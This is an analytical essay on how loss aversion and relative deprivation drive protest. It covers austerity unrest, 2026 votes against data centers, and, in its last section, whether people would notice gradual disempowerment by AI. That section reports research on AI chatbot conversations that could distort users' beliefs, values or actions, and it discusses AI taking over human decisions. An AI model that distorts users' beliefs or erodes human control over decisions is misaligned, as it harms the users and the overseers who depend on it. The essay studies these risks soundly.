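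For collective behavior, which included strikes, petitions and approval of political violence, the average correlation with deprivation was 0.15, rising to 0.23 in the best tests. If half of all people took part, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62 percent of the more deprived half did so, compared with 38 percent of the rest. For these outcomes, however, asking about feelings did not by itself strengthen the correlation, which was 0.14 with such questions and 0.15 with questions about the size of the gap alone. The stronger results came from tests that asked about feelings and also had people compare their group with others, so anger about one's own lot does not seem to be enough.

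Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether grievance or participation came first. For example, someone who joins a strike to support a friend may learn on the picket line how much more the managers earn.

### Feeling poor in Pakistan

Healy, Kosec and Mo (2017), in *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent*, tested Tocqueville's idea with an experiment in Pakistan. Interviewers visited people at home in 2012 and 2013 and subtly changed how well off they felt compared with others. One way to do this is to vary the income brackets in a survey question. If the lowest bracket covers most ordinary incomes, a typical family has to choose it and may conclude that others are doing better.

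The researchers also measured whether each household's situation had recently improved or worsened. Their model predicts the most discontent among people whose fortunes decline while they see signs that others are getting ahead, and the results supported this. According to Vanderbilt University's *Progress isn't progress unless it happens for you* (2017), which describes a sample of 2,090 households, Mo concluded that people "must feel they are doing well" for a booming economy to protect a government.

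This experiment is better evidence than a historical curve because chance determined who felt relatively poor. It supports a narrower claim than Davies's, though, because participants compared themselves with other people, not with a rising trend in their own lives. It also measured dissatisfaction with the government, and people can be dissatisfied for years without protesting.

In *Economic Grievances and Political Protest* (2019), Thomas Kurer and colleagues used European surveys to separate lasting economic disadvantage from a recent decline in people's prospects. Lasting disadvantage made people less likely to protest, while declining prospects made them more likely to. Studies that combine the two can therefore find that hardship has no effect.

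That result fits prospect theory, in which people respond to changes more than to levels. It also fits an explanation based on resources, since someone whose prospects have just worsened may still have the savings, colleagues and union membership that people tend to lose in long-term poverty.

### Budget cuts in Europe

Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* (2020) examined what happened when governments themselves caused the deterioration. It covers 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. For each year, they added up the riots, general strikes, demonstrations, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported.

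Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when government spending was rising as a share of GDP. Small cuts made no difference, but the average was 2.7 after cuts of more than 3 percent of GDP and about 4 after cuts of 5 percent or more.

Big spending cuts often come during recessions, which might cause unrest on their own. When Ponticelli and Voth accounted for growth, cuts still predicted unrest, and more strongly than the slump did. In an economy shrinking by 2 percent, increasing the cut from 1 to 10 percent of GDP raised the predicted number of incidents from about 0.1 to 0.7 per 10 million people. With the cut kept at 1 percent, a 10 percent contraction raised it to less than 0.3. This counts against the J-curve, in which a slump should lead to unrest whether or not the government cuts spending.

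The size of the effect is uncertain. A cut of 2.5 percent of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people. When the researchers used only the part of each cut predicted by neighboring countries' earlier budgets, the estimate was 1.7, about ten times as large. They suggest that governments avoid cuts when unrest is likely, which would make the lower estimate too low. But neighbors can influence unrest in other ways, and their budgets did not predict a country's own very strongly.

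Tax increases had little effect on unrest. Loss aversion does not explain this, because a household that pays $500 more in tax loses as much as one whose benefits fall by $500. Spending cuts may provoke more unrest because they concentrate losses on public employees and pensioners, who often have unions that can call a strike, but this is an inference, since the study did not record who protested. One exception is Bulgaria, where plans to raise taxes and social security contributions set off mass protests in late 2025. People there were already angry about corruption, and the government resigned.

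Growth in one year did not predict unrest the year before, so people either did not see downturns coming or did not protest over them. By contrast, French public employees struck in November and December 1995 as soon as Prime Minister Alain Juppé announced his austerity plan, and Italians protested in the fall of 1994 against cuts scheduled for 1995. In both countries people reacted to a loss that had not yet happened, but they knew who was proposing it and when it would come.

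In the 2020 article, cuts led to unrest mainly in full democracies, perhaps because repression made people elsewhere afraid to protest or because newspapers there did not report the unrest. *Austerity and Anarchy*, the 2011 working paper by Voth and Ponticelli, had found that autocracies and democracies responded in broadly similar ways, so the 2020 result depends on the method of analysis.

### Which expectations count

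People seem most likely to treat an expectation as a reference point when they think they have a right to what they expect, as pensioners do with their yearly increase. People who have only a general hope that life will get better have no specific date when they would feel cheated and nobody in particular to blame. That hope can also fade quickly, as it did among Black northerners after 1964.

The J-curve is of little use for forecasting revolts. A national average can rise while a region or class falls behind, and it does not show whom people compare themselves with. Davies also never specified how large the gap between expectations and reality had to be before people found it intolerable. Without that threshold, a researcher can always find a suitable downturn before a revolution.

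Recent uprisings show that revolt follows the economy only loosely. Korotayev (2024) describes the Arab Spring of 2011–2012 as a series of almost synchronized revolutions, uprisings and protests. The economies of a dozen countries are unlikely to have peaked and crashed at the same time, so people were probably also reacting to events in neighboring countries. The success of Tunisia's uprising could change what Egyptians thought was possible without affecting their incomes.

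Young protesters in Nepal brought down the government within days in September 2025, while the economy was growing modestly. They had been sharing pictures of politicians' children with designer goods and on foreign holidays before the government blocked 26 social media platforms. The comparison with a privileged elite fits relative deprivation, and the ban took away something people used every day. Police killed at least 19 protesters on the first day, which turned a protest about corruption and the ban into a revolt.

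Iran's recent protests followed a sharp economic decline, but without the long rise that comes first in the J-curve. They began in December 2025, when the currency collapsed and shopkeepers in Tehran closed their stores, and spread across the country before security forces crushed them in January 2026. Most Iranians had seen their living standards stagnate or fall for over a decade, so few can have expected steady improvement.

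## Homeowners, local opposition and the 2026 votes on data centers

A plan to put a huge building at the end of the street has a date and a developer to blame, unlike a general hope for a better life. Such plans bring out people who otherwise ignore local politics. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They chose tighter control in 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*).

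Opposition to data centers grew because people changed their beliefs about what a data center would bring. Residents were defending the neighborhoods they had, which fits loss aversion, but a year earlier the public was about evenly split over living near a data center, and people can't have become much more loss averse in twelve months.

### The house as an uninsured asset

The economist William Fischel gave the best-known explanation of local opposition in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001). A house is by far most owners' largest asset. They can't spread the risk across many houses, and although they can insure against fire, almost nobody sells insurance against a neighborhood's decline. Fischel argued that owners therefore watch local government closely and object even to projects that will probably do them no harm.

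Suppose a couple own a $400,000 house and owe $300,000 on it. A proposed factory would probably add $5,000 to its value, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the factory will be noisy and lower the value by $80,000. On average the couple would gain $750 (0.95 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 80,000), and an investor with a small share in every house in the country would welcome the factory. But the couple could lose four-fifths of their equity, so they have good reason to spend an evening opposing the permit.

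A loss-aversion coefficient of 2 would also turn the couple against the factory, because the possible loss would count as $8,000 against an expected gain of $4,750. But Fischel's argument doesn't depend on loss aversion, because ordinary risk aversion, which expected utility theory already allows for, is enough to make people guard an asset this large.

Some owners seem to be loss averse about their homes. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer (2001), in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, studied condominium sales in Boston in the 1990s. Owners who stood to get less than they had paid set higher asking prices than owners of similar apartments, by 25 to 35 percent of the expected shortfall. They apparently measured their losses from the purchase price. If so, someone who bought last year at the top of the market should fight a nearby project harder than a neighbor who bought an identical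 house in 1990. Recent buyers also tend to have larger mortgages, so a fair test would compare owners with similar equity.

### Who votes and who speaks

In *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder (2022) linked property deeds to the voting records of 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina. They followed the same people before and after they bought a home. Buying a home raised turnout in local elections by roughly five percentage points, and by nearly twice as much when a zoning question was on the ballot. The effect was larger for more expensive homes.

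People often buy a home when they marry, have children or decide to stay in a town, and any of these might lead them to vote more. The zoning result is harder to explain by these life changes. It fits Fischel's argument, but turnout records don't show which way the new owners voted or whether they were thinking about prices.

Planning meetings attract an even less typical group. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Nearly three-quarters of the people who commented on proposed housing owned their homes, compared with under half of registered voters. About 63 percent of commenters opposed the project and 15 percent supported it. Yet in 2010, 58 percent of Massachusetts voters chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier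 to build.

This gap between the meetings and the statewide vote is consistent with threatened losses mobilizing people more than possible gains do. But it is also consistent with people weighing the two equally, because most of the people who would move into an unbuilt apartment don't know that they would, and they may not yet live in the town.

Renters, who have no home value to protect, can also oppose nearby development. In *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018), Michael Hankinson combined a national survey with an exit poll in San Francisco, where rents were very high. More than four-fifths of the renters he polled wanted the city's housing supply to grow by 10 percent, but a majority also favored banning new market-rate housing in their own neighborhoods. Hankinson attributed this to fear that new buildings would push up nearby rents, which would make the renters' own homes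 less affordable.

Opposition to a local project can also cost a government votes. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, took decisions about wind farms away from local councils. Leah Stokes (2016), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, compared voting districts with and without turbines and found that the party lost 4 to 10 percentage points near turbines, an effect that extended about three kilometers. In 2011 the Liberals finished one seat short of a majority. Voters punished only the provincial government, which had made the policy, so they seem to have held the right politicians responsible. Everyone in the province benefited from cleaner power, and nobody had a comparable reason to reward the government for it. Stokes measured how people voted, so her estimates don't show whether turbines increased turnout.

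### Trenton, Ohio

In 2026 the developer Prologis was building a data center in Trenton, a city of about 13,000 people north of Cincinnati. The city also planned to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center. Opponents formed Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance (WATER) and petitioned to amend the city charter. Their amendment would ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 homes.

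Petitioners in Trenton gathered more than 300 valid signatures for a ballot measure on data centers, but the city council decided that this was below the charter's threshold (Nissley, 2026, *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?*). The measure reached the November ballot anyway, as Issue 17, and passed by 80 to 20 percent (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

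Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* that the vote blocked the annexation for Amazon. Shakur (2026) reported in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* that two days after the vote, city leaders again faced the question of whether the limit covered the Prologis building, which was already under construction, and nobody could yet say.

Residents of Trenton could easily trace the threat, because the proposals had addresses and named developers, and the council handling them met nearby. The loss they had in mind is less clear, though the group's name suggests that its members were worried about water and the environment rather than house prices. As with the minimum-wage measures, the vote is better evidence of opinion than of mobilization. The petition is better evidence that people mobilized, but only a few hundred signed it.

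### What forty victories can show

Opponents of data centers won nearly everywhere. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, voted "no" on an advisory question about whether the council should approve data centers, as did 83 percent in Chouteau Township, near St. Louis.

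A preference for keeping the neighborhood as it is could explain these results. Habitual "no" voting can't, because opponents in Trenton had to vote "yes".

The places that voted were not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which need opponents to collect signatures, and a town whose residents are content with its data center has little reason to hold a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* also lists attempts that failed. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, there was no vote because a judge ruled that the city's charter did not allow one on that ordinance. The figure of 40 wins out of 41 therefore overstates how often opponents succeed once they start a campaign.

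Public opinion doesn't determine how much political action people take. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had banned data centers, most of them temporarily, compared with only one Texas county. One likely reason is that Texas gives its counties very little power over land use. Texans may have been just as unhappy but had nobody local to petition.

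Three days after the election, Mayor Lauren McLean of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers", and the city council approved it on November 10. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the city had no applications for one. The homeowners Fischel describes would want protection against a small risk like this, but the proposal came from a politician who had just seen how people voted elsewhere. Weaver described politicians trying to avoid blame for losses. A mayor who blocks data centers before anyone has proposed one can claim credit for preventing a loss while giving up almost nothing, at least until a developer offers the city money.

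### From an even split to a majority against

In November 2025, the polling company YouGov conducted a survey for Harvard, asking 1,000 Americans how they would feel about large projects in their area. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that data centers averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57 and petrochemical plants 0.37. About 40 percent of respondents supported a nearby data center and 32 percent opposed one.

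Two-thirds of these people thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58 percent thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs and about as many expected economic growth. If losses weighed twice as much as gains of the same size, one would expect clear opposition, unless people thought the gains would be much larger than the losses. Instead, opinion was evenly split.

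Beliefs about quality of life predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other belief in the survey. People who expected electricity to get cheaper were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected it to get more expensive, but accounting for their other beliefs removed about half of that difference. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes quality of life as twice as important as electricity prices. By either figure, quality of life doesn't explain much. Someone who dislikes a data center for any reason will probably say that it would make life there worse, so the two answers may express the same feeling.

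Other pollsters asked about local data centers in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on a Gallup poll. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys taken four months apart.

| Survey | Date | Oppose | Support |
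|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | November 2025 | 32% | 40% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | About 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |

Gallup and Annenberg got very different answers at about the same time, so the wording of the question clearly matters. Gallup asked about an AI data center, and few people gave a neutral answer, while a quarter of Annenberg's later sample did. The 12-point rise between Annenberg's surveys is better evidence of a change than any comparison between pollsters.

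The Pew Research Center also repeated its questions (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). Between January and August, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent, and for local jobs from 15 to 24 percent. So people came to expect larger losses and smaller gains, which is enough to explain the change in opinion without loss aversion.

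Negativity bias may have helped bad news about data centers spread. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. But they counted news of a rejected project as a post against data centers, which must have inflated the 2.6 to 1 ratio. Comments on a hostile post can also disagree with it.

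### Are opponents readier to act?

In May 2026, 40 percent of Americans said they would consider signing a petition against a data center in their community, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). Fewer than one in ten would consider doing anything in support of one. This looks like strong evidence that a threatened loss motivates people more than a possible gain.

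However, the survey did not offer a petition in favor. The fairer comparison is between acts that people could choose on either side.

| Action people would consider | Against | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a local official | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| Speak at a local meeting | 25.5% | 8.9% |

For both acts, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. In Annenberg's surveys, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 2.3 to 1 in the spring and 4.4 to 1 in the summer, and the ratio in Verasight's survey fell between the two. Supporters may therefore have been about as ready to act as opponents, but fewer in number. A better survey would ask the same people about both their opinions and their plans, and compare opponents with supporters who felt equally strongly.

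People also do less than they say they would. In Frederick County, Maryland, which has about 300,000 residents, opponents of a large rezoning needed 15,611 signatures and collected 21,029 valid ones, according to Ballotpedia. Those who signed were fewer than one in ten of the county's adults, though some of the others would presumably have signed if a canvasser had reached them.

### Costs, trust and hostility to AI

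Homeownership poorly explains who dislikes data centers. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed a local one, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older, although older people are far more likely to own a house. Homeowners may still be the ones who attend hearings.

Data centers use a great deal of power and water, which explains some of the opposition. Clark and colleagues found that more than 45 percent of people named electricity use as their main environmental concern and 27 percent named water use. But people are less opposed to nuclear power plants, which can frighten them for other reasons. In Gallup's poll, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, compared with 71 percent who opposed a local data center.

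University of Virginia researchers looked for an explanation in a randomized experiment with 809 adults. Each person heard about a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people liked warehouses most and landfills least, and liked data centers less than nuclear plants.

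Participants expected data centers to benefit their own town less than any of the other facilities would. They also expected the benefits to grow with distance from the town and to be largest for the country as a whole. One in three people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group doubted that the jobs would come. If most of the benefits go elsewhere, people have reason to object even if they weigh losses and gains equally.

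They also distrusted the developers, rating them more likely than the other builders to break promises and to harm a community to get ahead. Secrecy may contribute to this distrust. In Koyama and colleagues' analysis, 34 percent of the arguments against data centers concerned how officials and companies chose the sites and what they kept from residents. Residents who distrust a developer could doubt any gain it promises and so consider only the losses.

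The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) nevertheless concludes that people who evaluate a data center are judging the whole AI industry. Its experiment doesn't establish this, because it randomly assigned the type of building, and data centers differ from warehouses in noise, power use and jobs as well as in their connection with AI. An experiment to isolate hostility to AI would need to describe the same building to everyone and vary only what its computers are for, such as training AI models or storing medical records.

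Other surveys do show concern about AI. In Verasight's poll, 44 percent said they would think about job losses from AI or automation when considering a local data center, and 37 percent said they would think about AI changing society for the worse, which may include a loss of human influence. A pollster working with ITIF, a think tank that favors building data centers, found that data centers were the least popular of ten kinds of development and linked this to worries about AI. But when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned local resources such as water and power, 22 percent mentioned quality of life and only 14 percent mentioned a negative view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

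Annenberg's surveys count most strongly against hostility to AI as the cause of the recent rise in opposition to local data centers. Opposition rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. Frequent users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent, compared with 64 percent). Dislike of AI could still have kept opposition high all along, or given people a reason to believe the bad news they heard about data centers in 2026.

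### What would buy support?

In June 2026, University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would make them support it. The median answer was $10,000. By household income, the median was $10,000 for people below $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above $150,000.

These sums are large, but loss aversion isn't needed to explain them. A household that expects to pay an extra $40 a month for electricity over 20 years would lose $9,600. Richer people may ask for more because their houses are worth more, as Fischel's argument implies, or because an extra thousand dollars matters less to them. People may also have been bargaining, since nobody was going to pay them.

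Another 22 percent of the non-supporters said they would accept only payments above $1 million, more than most American houses are worth. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2 would only double a household's plausible loss, which wouldn't come to that much. These respondents were probably refusing to put a price on the matter, perhaps because they distrust the company or object to the data center's purpose.

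To look for loss aversion, the researchers would need a second group. They could tell its members that a data center already had approval and ask how much they would pay to move it elsewhere. In many experiments with ordinary goods, people demand about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. A gap of that size here would suggest loss aversion, provided the researchers accounted for how income limits what people can pay.

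Companies can also offer to reduce the loss instead of compensating people for it. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies committed to covering related electricity costs and limiting local environmental damage. This suggests that at least some opponents care about practical harms. The poll may overstate what a real company could achieve, since residents would have to believe its promise.

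Voters may give little credit for a benefit even after they have received it. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and their taxes have helped keep property taxes down and schools well funded. Yet 51 percent of voters there thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, according to The Spokesman-Review. A tax increase that never happened is as hard to notice as the raise that the minimum-wage worker never got. One retiree did notice, and pointed out that local house values had also risen.

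In Jay, Maine, people stood to lose the data center itself. The town's paper mill closed in 2023, and after trouble finding another use for the site, the town approved a data center there. In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium that would have ended the deal. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it and said she would have signed a version that exempted Jay. The project was a gain compared with the town in 2026, but for anyone who still compared Jay with the years when the mill was running, it would recover part of a loss.

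## Would people feel a loss of human influence to AI?

Some AI researchers worry that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work and decisions that now depend on them, even while most lives seem to improve. This would be much harder to put to a vote than a data center in a particular town. Nobody has observed a loss of influence on that scale, so evidence about how people would react has to come from smaller cases. These suggest that people object when a company takes something from them but are often pleased when they hand over a decision themselves.

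### Richer, with a smaller share of the decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

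AI could remove that need. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to pay for labor. If companies can get the same work more cheaply from AI systems, less money will go to workers, who will then pay less tax. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as companies, agencies and individuals keep adopting AI because it works better and those who refuse fall behind.

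People would certainly notice absolute disempowerment, the worst version, in which they struggle to afford basic necessities in an economy that mostly serves AI systems. Relative disempowerment is the harder case, because people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

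Letting AI make decisions does not in itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may still be able to overrule or replace the systems and revise the arrangement. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. So the most important thing people could lose is the ability to regain influence, which they might go for years without using.

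Whether relative disempowerment feels like a loss depends on the reference point. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people decide how to use 90 of them while AI systems decide how to use the other 10. Twenty years later, the economy produces 400 units, and people decide how to use 160.

| What people compare the present with | Reference point | Present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
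| The amount they used to control | 90 | 160 | +70 |
| The share they used to control | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
| The amount they would control if they had kept their share | 360 | 160 | −200 |

People know their own incomes, but hardly anyone knows what share of an economy's decisions people make. Most would therefore make the first comparison and see a gain. The missing 200 units are a forgone gain, like the raise that minimum-wage workers never got. The erosion of the minimum wage should be even easier to notice, because the wage in dollars has stayed the same, while the amount people control in this example goes up.

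People's share of the economy still matters when they compete for something whose supply does not grow with it. A family with 78 percent more money can be outbid for land or electricity if AI companies' budgets have grown faster. The family might experience this loss of relative power as a high house price and blame the seller or the mayor.

A loss of income could also come late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. This pattern resembles Davies's J-curve, and workers would feel the fall whether they compared their wages with the past or with what they had expected. But if the government replaced the lost wages, workers might not feel they had lost anything else.

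### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a friend. They began posting petitions and farewells within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it as a tool. Lai used phrase lists to identify posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that made claims about rights, such as users' right to consent to changes. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 percent also made a claim about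 rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

Nearly all of this difference comes from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made claims about rights. Another 41 posts said explicitly that OpenAI had removed a choice but used milder language. Only 14.6 percent of those made such claims, about the same share as among posts that mentioned choice little or not at all. Someone who already thinks of the matter in terms of rights may also be more likely to write "forced", so these figures can't show that losing a choice led people to claim a right.

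The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so the evidence is weaker than the number of posts suggests. Because Lai searched for a protest hashtag, the study can't show what proportion of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users minded the change.

The protest nevertheless resembles earlier cases in which people mobilized. Users knew which day they lost GPT-4o and which company took it away, and their demand was simple. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai suggests that they were showing reactance, which may also explain why some voters turned out after officials threatened to purge them from the rolls. The users got GPT-4o back, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

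These users were defending their access to an AI system, not human influence over AI. GPT-4o had become a large part of some users' lives, and they experienced its removal as a loss. This suggests gradual disempowerment could be hard to reverse even if most people came to regret it. Once people rely on AI for advice or decisions, that reliance becomes the status quo, and a law that gave the decisions back to people might feel like a loss.

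### Pleased to hand over a decision

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies people who voluntarily hand over decisions. The two lead authors did the research at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their two coauthors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

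A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It could distort beliefs if Claude confirmed an unfounded suspicion of a plot. It could distort value judgments if the user let Claude decide whether a partner was a bad person, and actions if Claude wrote every message in a courtship and the user sent them unchanged.

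The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
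| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. These rates are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row of the table would amount to 76,000 conversations.

To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions all had above-average approval rates. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted, but above average when a user had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because the user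 didn't know they were false.

So people seem to dislike disempowerment once they recognize it, but this result is partly built into the method. The classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign of distortion, and people who regretted following Claude's advice would be expected to give the conversation a thumbs down.

The high approval for the other conversations is also hard to interpret. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone desperate for help with a breakup may be grateful for any reply. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

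These ratings also matter because AI companies use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the proportion of disempowering ones much. This kind of training may not make the problem worse, but companies can't rely on it to fix the problem.

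Situational disempowerment is also much narrower than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. People could follow their own values in daily life and still have almost no influence over their government. The study is most informative about the first step, when someone hands over a decision. Most people who do so probably feel helped.

### Jobs and votes

Losing a job should be easier to recognize than losing influence over society, because people already have the job and know what it pays. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews earlier research linking workers' exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties. Welfare payments did not seem to prevent this support, perhaps because the workers had lost status as well as income.

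Those workers did not necessarily blame automation. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments that informed American workers about how automation affects employment. The workers became convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their preferences on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Automation may therefore influence votes without people realizing it, and telling them about the connection changes little. But reading about automation in a survey is a much weaker experience than losing a job, and Zhang measured policy preferences, not political participation.

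Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them were no more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. They also took a less negative view of AI's effect on politics, possibly because many of them expected AI to improve the availability of work across their industry.

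People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about its political effects. In Britain they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". This increase in pessimism was steeper among workers who valued their job for its purpose, community or status than among those who worked mainly for pay, which fits the idea that money can't fully replace what they would lose. But people who are gloomy about AI in general may give gloomy answers to every question about it, and Jacobs stresses that the results are correlations.

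The survey also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to quit their jobs. About three-quarters of workers said they would leave for an income equal to their salary, while one in five would refuse even 120 percent of it. Among those who would accept one of the offers, the median acceptable income was 70 percent of salary. In many experiments, owners demand a premium to give up an ordinary object, but most of these workers would have given up their job for less than their salary. The comparison is far from exact, because they would also have gained free time.

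People who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less. In Kőszegi and Rabin's account, someone who already expects to lose a job has less to lose by giving it up. If that explains the result, years of predictions about AI could weaken the sense of loss before many layoffs occur. Alternatively, pessimistic people may simply settle for less.

If AI's profits paid for a generous basic income, many people might leave work willingly. They would also give up the ability to strike, but people asked about income and free time are unlikely to think of that.

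### Why the loss might pass unnoticed

Suppose a town council starts using an AI system to summarize letters from residents. Two years later the system also drafts the replies. Then it ranks applications for building permits, and eventually it approves the routine ones. Each change saves money and shortens the wait, so a resident who objected would have to argue for longer waits. After ten years the council still meets and votes, but it almost always confirms what the system recommends, even though it never voted to give up its authority.

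In the wider economy, competition obscures who is responsible. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that do not, and countries to face the same pressure. A manager who replaces ten analysts with AI can say, perhaps truthfully, that competition forced the decision. Arnold's conditions for blaming a politician are therefore hard to meet. And as with other forms of policy drift, people who want to preserve human influence would have to pass a law instead of blocking one.

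People may also get used to each new arrangement. If the share they control in the earlier example falls steadily from 90 to 40 percent over 20 years, it drops by 2.5 points a year. If people judged what was normal by the previous eight years, the upper end of Moore and colleagues' estimate for weather, they would never see a fall of more than 20 of the total 50 points. Young people would start from an even lower level and, like the photocopying shop's replacement worker, might not feel entitled to something they had never had.

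Kulveit and colleagues add that people have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over. In time the council's staff might no longer know how to judge a permit application. Going back to human decisions would then make the service worse, so residents would have a good reason to oppose the change.

### Why people might resist anyway

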